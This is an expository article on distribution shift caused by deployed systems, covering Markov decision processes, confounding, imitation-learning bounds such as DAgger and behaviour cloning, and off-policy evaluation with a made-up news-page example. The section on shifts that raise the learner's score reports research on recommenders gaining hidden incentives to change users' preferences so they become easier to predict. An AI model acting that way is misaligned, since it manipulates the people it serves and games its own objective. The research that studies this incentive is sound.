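# How reinforcement learning and causal methods handle distribution shift caused by a deployed system

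## How a deployed policy changes the data it meets

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Sometimes the system doesn't cause the mismatch. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction algorithm that was trained on summer data and then meets snowy roads. In other cases the system causes the mismatch itself. When a program approves loans or picks the top story on a news page, the effects of its decisions appear in the next batch of data. Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome. If a collision-warning system works, drivers brake and the collisions it predicted don't happen.

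Most of the tools for this problem come from reinforcement learning and causal inference. Reinforcement learning trains a system to act in ways that collect reward. Causal inference works out which outcomes an action causes and which are only correlated with it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) remark in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields developed with almost no contact, although both deal with what would happen under actions that nobody has yet taken.

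### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic set-up as an agent that interacts with an external environment. The agent uses a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. After each action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses the policy to choose again. This set-up is usually formalized as a Markov decision process, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines as a tuple $(S, A, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$.

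For a shop that manages its stock, the set of states $S$ could be a full shelf and an empty shelf, checked each morning, and the set of actions $A$ could be reordering and not reordering. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that tomorrow's state is $s'$, given today's state $s$ and action $a$, and $d_0$ is the distribution of the state on the first morning. The reward $r(s, a)$ is the day's profit, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later profit count for less. "Markov" means that, given today's state and action, the probability of tomorrow's state doesn't depend on earlier days.

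A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Let it run up to a horizon $H$, the last time step that counts, and it produces a trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions with probability

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The aim of training is a policy with a high expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

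In this product, the factors $d_0$ and $T$ belong to the environment and stay the same under any policy, so a new policy changes only the factor $\pi$. But each state depends on the actions before it, so changing $\pi$ also changes how often each state occurs. The state-visit distribution, which Levine and colleagues write as $d^\pi(s)$, is this frequency averaged over the time steps.

Suppose a full shelf sells out by the next morning with probability 0.2, and a reorder always fills an empty shelf by the next morning. If a manager reorders every time the shelf is empty, it will be empty on about 17% of mornings in the long run. If a policy reorders on only a quarter of the mornings when the shelf is empty, that figure rises to 44%, even though the customers and the supplier behave exactly as before.

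### Training on a record and training by acting

Reinforcement learning began as an online method. The policy acts, the algorithm uses the results to improve the policy, and the improved policy acts again, so the learner's current behaviour keeps producing the training data. Data are called on-policy if they come from the policy now in training and off-policy if they come from any other policy, including earlier versions of the same one. As Levine and colleagues explain, many online algorithms store the experience from all earlier versions of the policy and learn from all of it.

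In offline training, a new policy learns from a fixed set of records and acts in the world only after training ends. The records come from a logging policy (often called a "behaviour policy"), which may be a human or a machine. Levine and colleagues use health care to show why someone would accept this restriction. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and a half-trained one would be unacceptable, but hospitals already hold the treatment histories of real patients.

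Standard supervised learning, in which a model learns to match recorded answers, achieves its accuracy on new data that come from the same source as the training data. Offline reinforcement learning deliberately breaks that condition. A policy trained on a hospital's records is useful to the extent that it acts differently from the clinicians in those records, but when it does, it goes beyond the data that support it. Levine and colleagues describe this as a "what if" problem, in which the algorithm has to estimate the outcome of a course of action that the records don't contain.

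Whether training is offline or online also depends on the time scale. A firm might train a model every night on that day's customer data and deploy it every morning. Each night's training is offline because the data set is fixed, but over a month the firm is training online.

### Observing an action and setting one

When a deployed policy sets an action, the outcome may differ from what followed that action in records of people's choices. Bareinboim and colleagues demonstrate this with a clinic that has two treatments, here called a tablet and an injection. The patients' ages, which the record omits, are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. The physicians give the tablet to everyone aged 0.8 or more and the injection to everyone younger. Patients recover on the tablet if their age is below 0.4, and on the injection if it is below $0.4 - \Delta$, for some $\Delta$ between 0 and 0.4.

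When $\Delta = 0.1$, the tablet would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and the injection would cure 30%. But in the record, nobody on the tablet recovers, because only the oldest patients received it, while the injection has a recovery rate of $0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5\%$. Anyone who ranked the treatments by the record would pick the injection, and more records of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong choice.

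Causal inference uses different notation for the two quantities. $P(Y \mid A = a)$ is the distribution of the outcome $Y$ among cases where someone happened to take action $a$. $P(Y \mid do(A = a))$ is its distribution when an intervention sets the action to $a$. In the tablet example, the probability of recovery is 0 under the first and 0.4 under the second. Age is the confounder because it affects both the recorded action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to selection, since selecting only the cases with action $a$ also changes the distribution of the hidden cause. In this example, the patients who took the tablet were all old.

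Without confounding, the next state and reward have the same distribution whether an action is set by intervention or merely observed in the data. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes this condition as $P(s', r \mid s, do(a)) = P(s', r \mid s, a)$. When it holds, the ordinary equations of reinforcement learning apply unchanged. In practice, this requires the state to include everything that influenced both the logging policy and the outcome.

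This problem is separate from a change in frequencies. Suppose the clinic still gave the tablet to one patient in five, but chose those patients by lot. The same people would come in and each treatment would be as common as before, but the recovery rate among patients given the tablet would rise from 0 to 40%.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) examines sequence models, which predict the next item in a series, when they are used as controllers. If such a model picks an action by predicting it and then takes that action as part of its input history, it can wrongly treat its own choice as evidence about the task. The paper proposes treating each action the model generates as an intervention, so that the model learns about the task only from the action's effects.

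### Four ways the data change

Deployment can change the data in four ways, and a method that handles one of them may do nothing for another.

The policy may visit new states even when the environment has not changed, as happens in the shop that reorders late. The shop's records contain fewer mornings with an empty shelf than the late-ordering policy will face, and never two in a row. If profit depends on how long the shelf has been empty, because regular customers give up after the second day, the policy reaches states for which there are no records. *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same problem for websites, where a learned policy can reach situations at rates very different from those in the log and choose unreasonable actions in the unfamiliar ones.

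A deployed policy may also take actions that the records barely cover. For example, doctors at a hospital may have given a drug at a high dose to only a dozen of many thousands of patients, while a new policy prescribes that dose routinely. The patients are the same as before, but the data have poor coverage, meaning they contain few examples of the situations and actions that the new policy would produce. Training makes this problem worse because it looks for the action with the highest estimated reward, and an estimate based on a dozen cases can be high by luck. *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies how many advertisements to show in a user's session, identifies severe overestimation of unfamiliar state-action pairs as the likely result.

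An environment response is a change in people, markets or other surroundings that happens because a policy was deployed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model associates Oxfords with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts deciding loans by footwear, every applicant soon wears Oxfords, but nobody has become more likely to repay. Predictions can cause an environment response as well as decisions, which is the subject of *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). Unlike the shop's customers, the lender's applicants have changed their behavior, so shoes no longer predict repayment and a larger sample of old loans would not help.

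How much this differs from visiting new states depends on what the state description includes. If the lender's data recorded what each applicant knew about the footwear rule, the change of shoes would be one more transition in a fixed environment, and $T$ would cover it. Real lenders don't record this knowledge, and no applicant in the records from before the rule had heard of it.

The last of the four shifts, learner-induced shift, is auto-induced distributional shift that happens while the learner is still training, so that it can affect what the learner comes to do. Dive into Deep Learning gives predictive policing as the example. A model forecasts crime by neighbourhood, and the police send more patrols where the forecast is high. The extra patrols discover more crime there, and those discoveries enter the training data for the next version of the model, which forecasts still more crime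 in the same streets. The lender's rule stays fixed while the public changes, whereas this model is retrained on data that its own forecasts helped change.

Outside change and learner-induced change usually arrive together, and a learner that sees only its data stream can't easily tell them apart. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, separates them on paper. Her example is a recommender that updates its model from users' responses while its recommendations reshape what those users like. For each time step she adds the movement of the data distribution that would have occurred anyway to a weighted term for the movement that the learner's policy causes, and sums over $T$ steps to get a drift budget $C_T$. She then bounds the gap between measured performance and performance on the very next distribution by a quantity of order

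$$T^{-1/2} + \frac{C_T}{T}.$$

In Zaichyk's bound on how well past performance predicts the next step, the first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more data. The second is the average drift per step, which more data cannot reduce if the learner keeps moving its users at a steady pace. Zaichyk also proves a matching lower bound for one standard class of problems, so no better analysis can remove the second term for that class. The bound does not address whether the movement is good for anyone.

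### Shifts that raise the learner's score

The policing loop would run whether or not it improved the model's score, but some learners can score higher by changing the data they receive. Krueger and colleagues describe a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its designers want it to raise that score only by predicting its users better, but it can also do so by changing who its users are or what they like, until they are easier to predict.

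Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues address a related problem in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an early abstract for a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. They acknowledge a large body of work in reinforcement learning and causal machine learning on the shift that follows from deploying a system "previously trained offline", but call their own goal "similar, but distinct". They are concerned that online training with meta-learning, in which an outer loop selects or tunes learners by their results, can give a learner a hidden incentive to cause distributional shift.

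The two concerns differ in whether the data change after training ends or while it continues. If training ends before deployment, the shift may ruin the policy's performance, and engineers want to predict or limit the damage, but it can't change what the policy learned. If training continues, the algorithm adjusts or selects a learner partly on the consequences of its outputs. A learner whose outputs happen to make the data easier may then score better, though nobody wrote that aim into its objective. The 2020 paper supports this claim with small experiments in which adding an outer loop changed learners' behaviour while the performance measure stayed the same.

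Offline training gives some protection against a policy learning to change its users, because a candidate policy can't alter a fixed record. Krueger and colleagues regard it as a common but brittle way to avoid that incentive. Nightly retraining lets the deployed policy influence its own training data again. A long horizon can also bring the incentive back, even when the record is fixed. If the records follow the same users for months, an offline algorithm that maximises total reward can learn which actions made users easier to please and train a policy to repeat them. Much of reinforcement learning would count this as success, since the method is meant to move the environment into high-reward states, but on a news page it may be what the designers hoped to avoid. A more accurate estimate of the policy's effect on readers doesn't settle whether the policy should be rewarded for that effect.

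### A news page

Most of these difficulties arise in a made-up example simple enough to work out by hand. A news page has one prominent slot, and its log holds 10,004 visits.

| Item in the slot | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm story | 9,000 | 1,800 | 20% |
| Alarming story | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Quiz | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The action is the choice of item, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If one visit doesn't affect the next, the horizon is a single step. The logging policy showed a calm story about 90% of the time, an alarming one about 10%, and a quiz on roughly one visit in 2,500. Its overall click rate was 21%. These counts don't show why the page ran an alarming story when it did.

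Readers of this page tire of alarm. If $a$ is the share of alarming stories among the stories shown, the click rate on an alarming story is

$$0.32 - 0.2a,$$

while calm stories stay at 0.20 whatever the mix. At the logged share, $a = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.30, which agrees with the table. Every further ten percentage points of alarm take two points off the click rate of alarming stories. The page's owner doesn't have this formula. The log comes from a single value of $a$, so it holds one point on the line and no hint of the slope.

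Krueger and colleagues would class the tiredness as concept shift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$, because the same reader responds differently to the same story. Readers leaving the site in disgust would cause covariate shift, a change in $P(x)$, which the example avoids by keeping the readership constant. A fuller model could include each reader's recent exposure to alarm in the state, which would make tiredness an ordinary transition in a multi-step problem. The page could also retrain each night on the day's clicks, and each night's policy would then set the value of $a$ under which readers click the next day.

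## Errors that build up when a policy copies demonstrations

The simplest way to get a policy from records is imitation learning, which trains the policy to copy demonstrations by an expert. The expert may be a person or a program. Imitation learning needs no reward, which helps with tasks such as steering a car that are far easier to demonstrate than to score with a formula. Its most basic form, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the expert's action from the recorded state.

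*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes an early self-driving car, trained by copying demonstrations, that steered towards the edge of the road and could not get back. People who drive well keep to the middle of the lane, so their demonstrations contain almost no examples of a car at the edge. A small steering error moves the cloned policy slightly off centre, where it has fewer training examples, so its next error is likely to be larger. As with the shop that reorders late, the policy has changed how often each state occurs, although the road is the same.

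### The quadratic bound

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much reward this drift can lose. Suppose a run lasts $H$ steps, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the expert $\pi^*$ always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone $\hat\pi$ would disagree with the expert at step $t$, in the states that occur when the expert is in control. Let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the run.

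Until the clone first disagrees, its run is identical to one the expert would have produced. The first disagreement therefore comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$. After that the clone may be in states that no demonstration shows, and in the worst case it earns nothing for the rest of the run, a loss of at most $H$. Adding up over the steps gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon_t H \;=\; H^2 \epsilon.$$

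With an average error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the bound allows an expected loss of 10 out of a possible total reward of 100. A clone can lose that much if all its errors fall on the first step, because it then goes wrong immediately in one run out of ten and loses all 100 points in that run. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, later errors lose less reward, and the worst-case expected loss is about 5. In both cases, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the possible loss. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and point to examples in which the loss does grow with the square of the horizon.

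### Mistakes that an expert could repair

Many mistakes can be corrected, but the quadratic bound assumes that the learner never recovers from one. If a car is half a metre off centre, for example, a competent driver needs only a few seconds to bring it back. Ross and colleagues measure how much a single mistake matters with $u$, the most that expected total reward can fall if the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. Later work calls this quantity recoverability.

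To use it, imagine a policy that follows the learner for the first $t$ steps and the expert afterwards. Extending the learner's share by one step lowers the expected reward by at most $u$ times the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at that step. Extending it step by step from 0 to $H$ gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; u H \epsilon',$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the rate of disagreement in the states that the learner itself visits. If a mistake costs at most 1 to recover from and $\epsilon'$ is 0.001, the loss over 100 steps is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ is as large as $H$ and the quadratic bound returns.

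A cloned driving policy might err once in a thousand steps on the expert's states but half the time at the edge of the road, and more demonstrations of good driving would barely reduce that second error rate, $\epsilon'$. To lower it, someone has to specify the right action in the states the learner reaches.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues built an algorithm around this requirement and called it DAgger, for dataset aggregation. Each round $i$ has five steps:

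1. Form a mixed policy that takes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's action otherwise.
2. Run the mixed policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states, whoever was in control at the time.
4. Add these pairs of state and action to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Retrain the learner on the whole collection.

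The expert has full control in the first round, so $\beta_1 = 1$, and $\beta_i$ then falls towards zero. In the simplest version, the expert has no control from the second round on. Keeping some expert control for longer stops the poor early policies from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach. After $N$ rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

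The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that must choose repeatedly while the loss they face keeps changing. Write $\ell_i(\pi)$ for the training loss of a policy $\pi$ on the states from round $i$, and choose a loss that is never smaller than the rate of disagreement with the expert. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight:

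$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;-\; \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi) \;\le\; \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0.$$

Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards around a single lowest point. Once the expert's share of control is negligible, $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is the learner's loss in its own states. At least one of the $N$ policies does at least as well as the average, so its loss in its own states is at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best policy in hindsight. That policy's shortfall against the expert is then at most about $uH\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. With enough runs in each round, the number of rounds needed for this bound grows roughly in proportion to $uH$.

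The weak point is $\epsilon_N$, because it averages over every round, including states that only the poor early policies reached, and stays large if no available policy can copy the expert in all of them. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that follows lanes well but avoids collisions badly. Its average performance can look good even though it has to do both. Lee and colleagues prefer dynamic regret, which compares each round's policy with the best policy for that round's states. DAgger does not guarantee low dynamic regret, and its policies may never settle, because each retraining also changes the states the next policy has to handle. Convergence requires the visited states to change gradually enough as the policy changes. In simulated pole-balancing and walking tasks, Lee and colleagues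 observed policies that failed to settle, and they restored convergence with a regularization term that adapts during training.

### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person demonstrated steering on a track that floats in space, and a linear controller chose the steering from a small image five times a second. Each round of training added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples. A policy trained only on the person's driving did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. The policy from an earlier iterative method, a random mixture of policies, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

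In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and so its demonstrations never showed how to get free. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those positions, and in later rounds the learner jumped free. It covered about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

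In the handwriting task, a program read words letter by letter and used its guess for one letter to help with the next. Training it with the correct previous letter always supplied gave 83.6% accuracy per letter, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The feedback was weaker than in the games because a wrong letter affects only one small part of the next input, so there was much less drift to correct.

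Laskey and colleagues give three reasons why DAgger is awkward to use on a physical robot: labelling is tedious for the human supervisor, the robot can enter dangerous states during training, and repeated retraining takes a lot of computation. Their alternative, DART, leaves the expert in control and adds random disturbances to the expert's actions, so that the demonstrations show how to recover. It adjusts the size of the disturbances to match the errors that the trained robot is likely to make. On a simulated humanoid, the disturbances reduced the expert's reward by 5% during training, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less than the expert. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART did 62% better on average than behaviour cloning. The supporting theory assumes that disturbances don't affect the supervisor's judgement, which may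 not be true of people.

### Cloning with a different loss

For more than a decade, the contrast between $H^2\epsilon$ and $uH\epsilon'$ was the standard argument for having an expert label the learner's states. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the apparent gap came from the choice of loss and from how researchers had analysed it.

This version of cloning minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over all recorded steps. Engineers already use this loss widely, including to train language models. Because logarithms turn products into sums, minimising the loss selects the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable, so it fits the policy to whole runs as well as single steps.

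This matters at one point in the derivation of the quadratic bound. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. The loss is at most $H\rho$, and the older argument then replaced $\rho$ with the sum of the error rates at each step, $H\epsilon$. Foster and colleagues bound $\rho$ directly. It has the same value whether the expert or the clone is in control, since the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so the expert's demonstrations are enough to learn about it. For $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

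$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$ and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. A clone that departs from the expert in one run out of a thousand loses at most 0.1 over 100 steps, and nobody has had to label the learner's own states.

The quadratic bound still holds for a given error rate per step, but the number of demonstrations needed for a given quality now grows like $H$ instead of $H^2$. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this in general. They construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any learner's expected loss is at least of order $H/n$, even if the learner can query an expert and each mistake adds at most 1 to the loss.

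The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the expert is deterministic. If the expert randomises and every step can earn reward, a learner may need on the order of $H^2$ demonstrations, even if it can query the expert. The second is that the policy shares parameters across steps, as most practical systems do, so that $\log|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with the horizon. With a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns and DAgger keeps its advantage. The third assumption, that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, is harder to defend.

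In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the clone the same neural-network architecture as the expert so that it could represent the expert's policy. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow significantly with the length of the run after they rescaled the rewards. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order. They think this is because the expert has to be more complex when the sequences are longer.

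In practice a learner often can't represent its expert's policy. A small language model may be imitating a larger one, or a demonstrator may have seen something a robot's sensors miss. The second case can also lead to causal confusion, where a policy copies a by-product of the expert's decision instead of its cause. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when the learner can't represent the expert, error can again grow with the horizon $H$, the number of steps in a run. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the learner's runs and the expert's. If the best policy the learner can represent has an error of 0.001, cloning with the logarithmic loss can return one with an error about $H$ times as large, or 0.1 over 100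 steps, ignoring constants.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training objective that sums losses over steps has this weakness, including the objectives used in online imitation learning. Labelling the states that the learner itself reaches therefore does not always solve the problem. A different kind of estimator avoids the growth in error in principle, but it requires a nested optimisation that is impractical at scale.

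### Continuous actions

The analysis by Foster and colleagues measures whether the policy's action exactly matches the expert's, which suits moves in a game or words in a sentence. A policy that sets a steering angle will almost never reproduce the expert's angle exactly, so $\rho$ is 1 however close the two angles are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the horizon.

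Their result is striking because the systems they study look safe. Any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody touches the controls and when the expert is using them. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and so is the learner, apart from any random noise that doesn't depend on the state. A learner can reach a small error $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's states from $n$ demonstrations, yet for some system in the family its error when it acts is at least of order

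$$\min\left\{1.05^{H} \epsilon_n,\; \text{a cap that depends on how smooth the learner is}\right\}.$$

The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations aren't enough to tell which system produced them, and the controls that stabilize one system make the other unstable. A learner could stay safe by applying zero input, but then it would not be copying the expert. In a simulation of one such system, zero input did worse than the learned policies at first and better than all of them later.

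The argument covers any method that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning algorithms that use rewards. The learner can get around it by committing to several actions before it looks at the state again, which is called action chunking, or by drawing its actions from a more flexible random distribution, as diffusion policies do. Both techniques reduced the error in simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues. Plain cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around its usual path, which DART's disturbances are meant to achieve. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in the error.

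These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues used a walking robot that also has continuous actions, and cloning did not get worse as the runs got longer. Still, someone cloning a controller for a physical machine can't rely on the linear bound.

### DAgger for software agents

Researchers are using DAgger again to train language models that work as agents. A coding agent searches a code base, edits files and runs tests over many turns. Its state is the whole session history, so an early mistake remains part of every later state. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two student models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to imitate a 30-billion-parameter coding model.

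At each turn, a random draw decides whether the teacher or the student acts, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher labels every state reached in the session with the action it would take there, even when the student acted, and the student trains on those labels. In a variant, the student controls the first part of the session and the teacher finishes it.

The baselines start from the same students. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on the teacher's sessions that pass the tests. GRPO uses reinforcement learning and rewards the student only for the final outcome. On-policy distillation lets the student act throughout and trains it to match the teacher's word probabilities. The scores are the percentages of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, of which Li and colleagues could run 466.

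| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, teacher finishes the session | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These figures are useful only for comparing the methods. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* rated it "Flawed" in September. The evidence for DAgger is moderate. Its lead over on-policy distillation is 17 or 18 of 466 tasks, and the sampling error on each score is about two percentage points. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the lead was one task for the smaller student and three for the larger. GRPO trained on a much smaller set of problems than the others, so its low scores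 are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

The measurements of drift support the explanation more directly. Li and colleagues let the 4B student act alone and measured how far its word probabilities were from the teacher's in the states it reached. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. A student that trains only on the teacher's sessions can evidently get worse at handling its own sessions. Ross and colleagues set out to correct this effect in 2011.

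### What DAgger needs

DAgger needs an expert that is available during training and knows what to do in situations it would never have got into itself. This is easy to arrange for a software agent, because the teacher is another model that can respond at every turn. It is much harder with a human driving expert, who has to label thousands of moments from a drive in which the learned policy steers badly.

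DAgger also needs an environment that doesn't change in response to the learner. The learner influences its own training data, because its actions determine which states the expert labels next. In a fixed environment this does little harm. A policy that nearly always agrees with the expert in its own states loses at most $uH\epsilon'$, even if it has drifted towards states where the expert is easy to copy. But DAgger keeps the labels from earlier rounds, and they are useful only if the same action is still right in the same state. That is true of a race track, and of a code base that is reset before each attempt.

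It would not be true of the news page. Suppose an editor labelled each visit with the story to run. When one story in ten is alarming, an alarming story draws more clicks than a calm one, so the editor might reasonably choose it. If the learner copied that choice until alarming stories filled more than 60% of the slots, they would draw fewer clicks than calm ones, but the early visits in the data would still be labelled with alarming stories. In any case, the page has no such editor, and its owner has only the log and no one to ask which story each reader would have clicked.

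## Estimating from logs how a new policy would perform

The news page's owner wants to show an alarming story on 90% of visits and a calm one on the other 10%. A live trial would measure how many clicks this policy brings, but it would expose real readers to it. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the result from a log that a different policy produced. This requires less of the log than training does. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the log only has to cover what a policy would do in order to evaluate it, while finding a good policy requires a log that covers what the best policy would do.

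### Importance weighting

Take a task with a single step. Let $\pi_0$ be the logging policy and $\bar r(s,a)$ the average reward after action $a$ in state $s$. The new policy's expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d_0(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \bar r(s,a) = \sum_s d_0(s) \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\, \bar r(s,a).$$

The second form only multiplies and divides by $\pi_0(a \mid s)$, but it is an average over the states and actions that the logging policy produces, so a log can estimate it. The ratio is the importance weight $w$: the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. For $n$ recorded visits the estimate is

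$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i.$$

This method is also called inverse propensity scoring, because "propensity" is another word for the logging policy's probability of choosing an action. On the news page, the method gives the following.

| Item | Visits | Share in the log | Share under the new policy | Weight | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm story | 9,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1,800 | 200 |
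| Alarming story | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 300 | 2,700 |

The four quiz visits have weight 0 because the new policy never shows a quiz. Dividing 2,900 weighted clicks by 10,000 visits gives an estimated click rate of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the logging policy.

Most of that estimate comes from the 1,000 alarming visits. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

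which comes to about 1,230 here. The 10,000 calm and alarming visits carry roughly as much information about the new policy as 1,230 visits under the policy itself would. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, a study of advertising at Meta, use the same formula to detect when a few records dominate.

### When the weights are valid

The owner has to know how likely the page was to take each logged action at the time. The overall shares in the table are enough only if the page used the same probabilities on every visit. If it showed alarming stories on 40% of evening visits and hardly any morning visits, evening and morning visits need different weights. Netflix avoids the problem by running its own exploration policy and recording each probability as it serves the image. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes inverse propensity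 scoring on these records as the company's primary offline measure for choosing artwork and video previews.

Reweighting the log also requires coverage, which means the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same situation. Otherwise, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Because the page has never run a sports video, reweighting its log can't estimate how one would perform.

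There must also be no confounder. If an editor ran alarming stories when big news had already made readers eager to click, the news caused part of the 30% click rate, and the weights do not correct that error. Methods for unrecorded confounders need further assumptions. A random draw by the page's software rules out confounding because nothing that affects readers also affects the draw.

Finally, the environment must stay the same. The estimate of 0.29 holds only if readers respond as they did when one story in ten was alarming, but this page's readers tire of alarming stories as they see more of them.

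### Large weights

Suppose the owner also considers showing a quiz on 10% of visits and a calm story on the rest, and that the page's software chose a quiz with probability 1 in 2,500 on the logged visits. Each quiz visit then has a weight of 250, and each calm-story visit has a weight of 1. The estimate is 0.255, of which 0.075 comes from just three clicks on quizzes.

Clipping limits the influence of such records. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) discard every record whose weight exceeds a limit, then bound how much this could lower the estimate. Without the quiz visits, the estimate falls to 0.18. The new policy would show a quiz on a tenth of visits, where the click rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the policy's true click rate is between 0.18 and 0.28, apart from sampling error of just under one percentage point. Bottou and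 colleagues call the range that comes from poor coverage the inner interval and the range that comes from sampling error the outer interval. A longer log can narrow the outer interval, but narrowing the inner one requires a different experiment, in this case one that shows the quiz more often. A milder form of clipping keeps the records whose weights exceed the limit but lowers those weights to the limit. When rewards can't be negative, both forms make the estimate too low on average but less variable.

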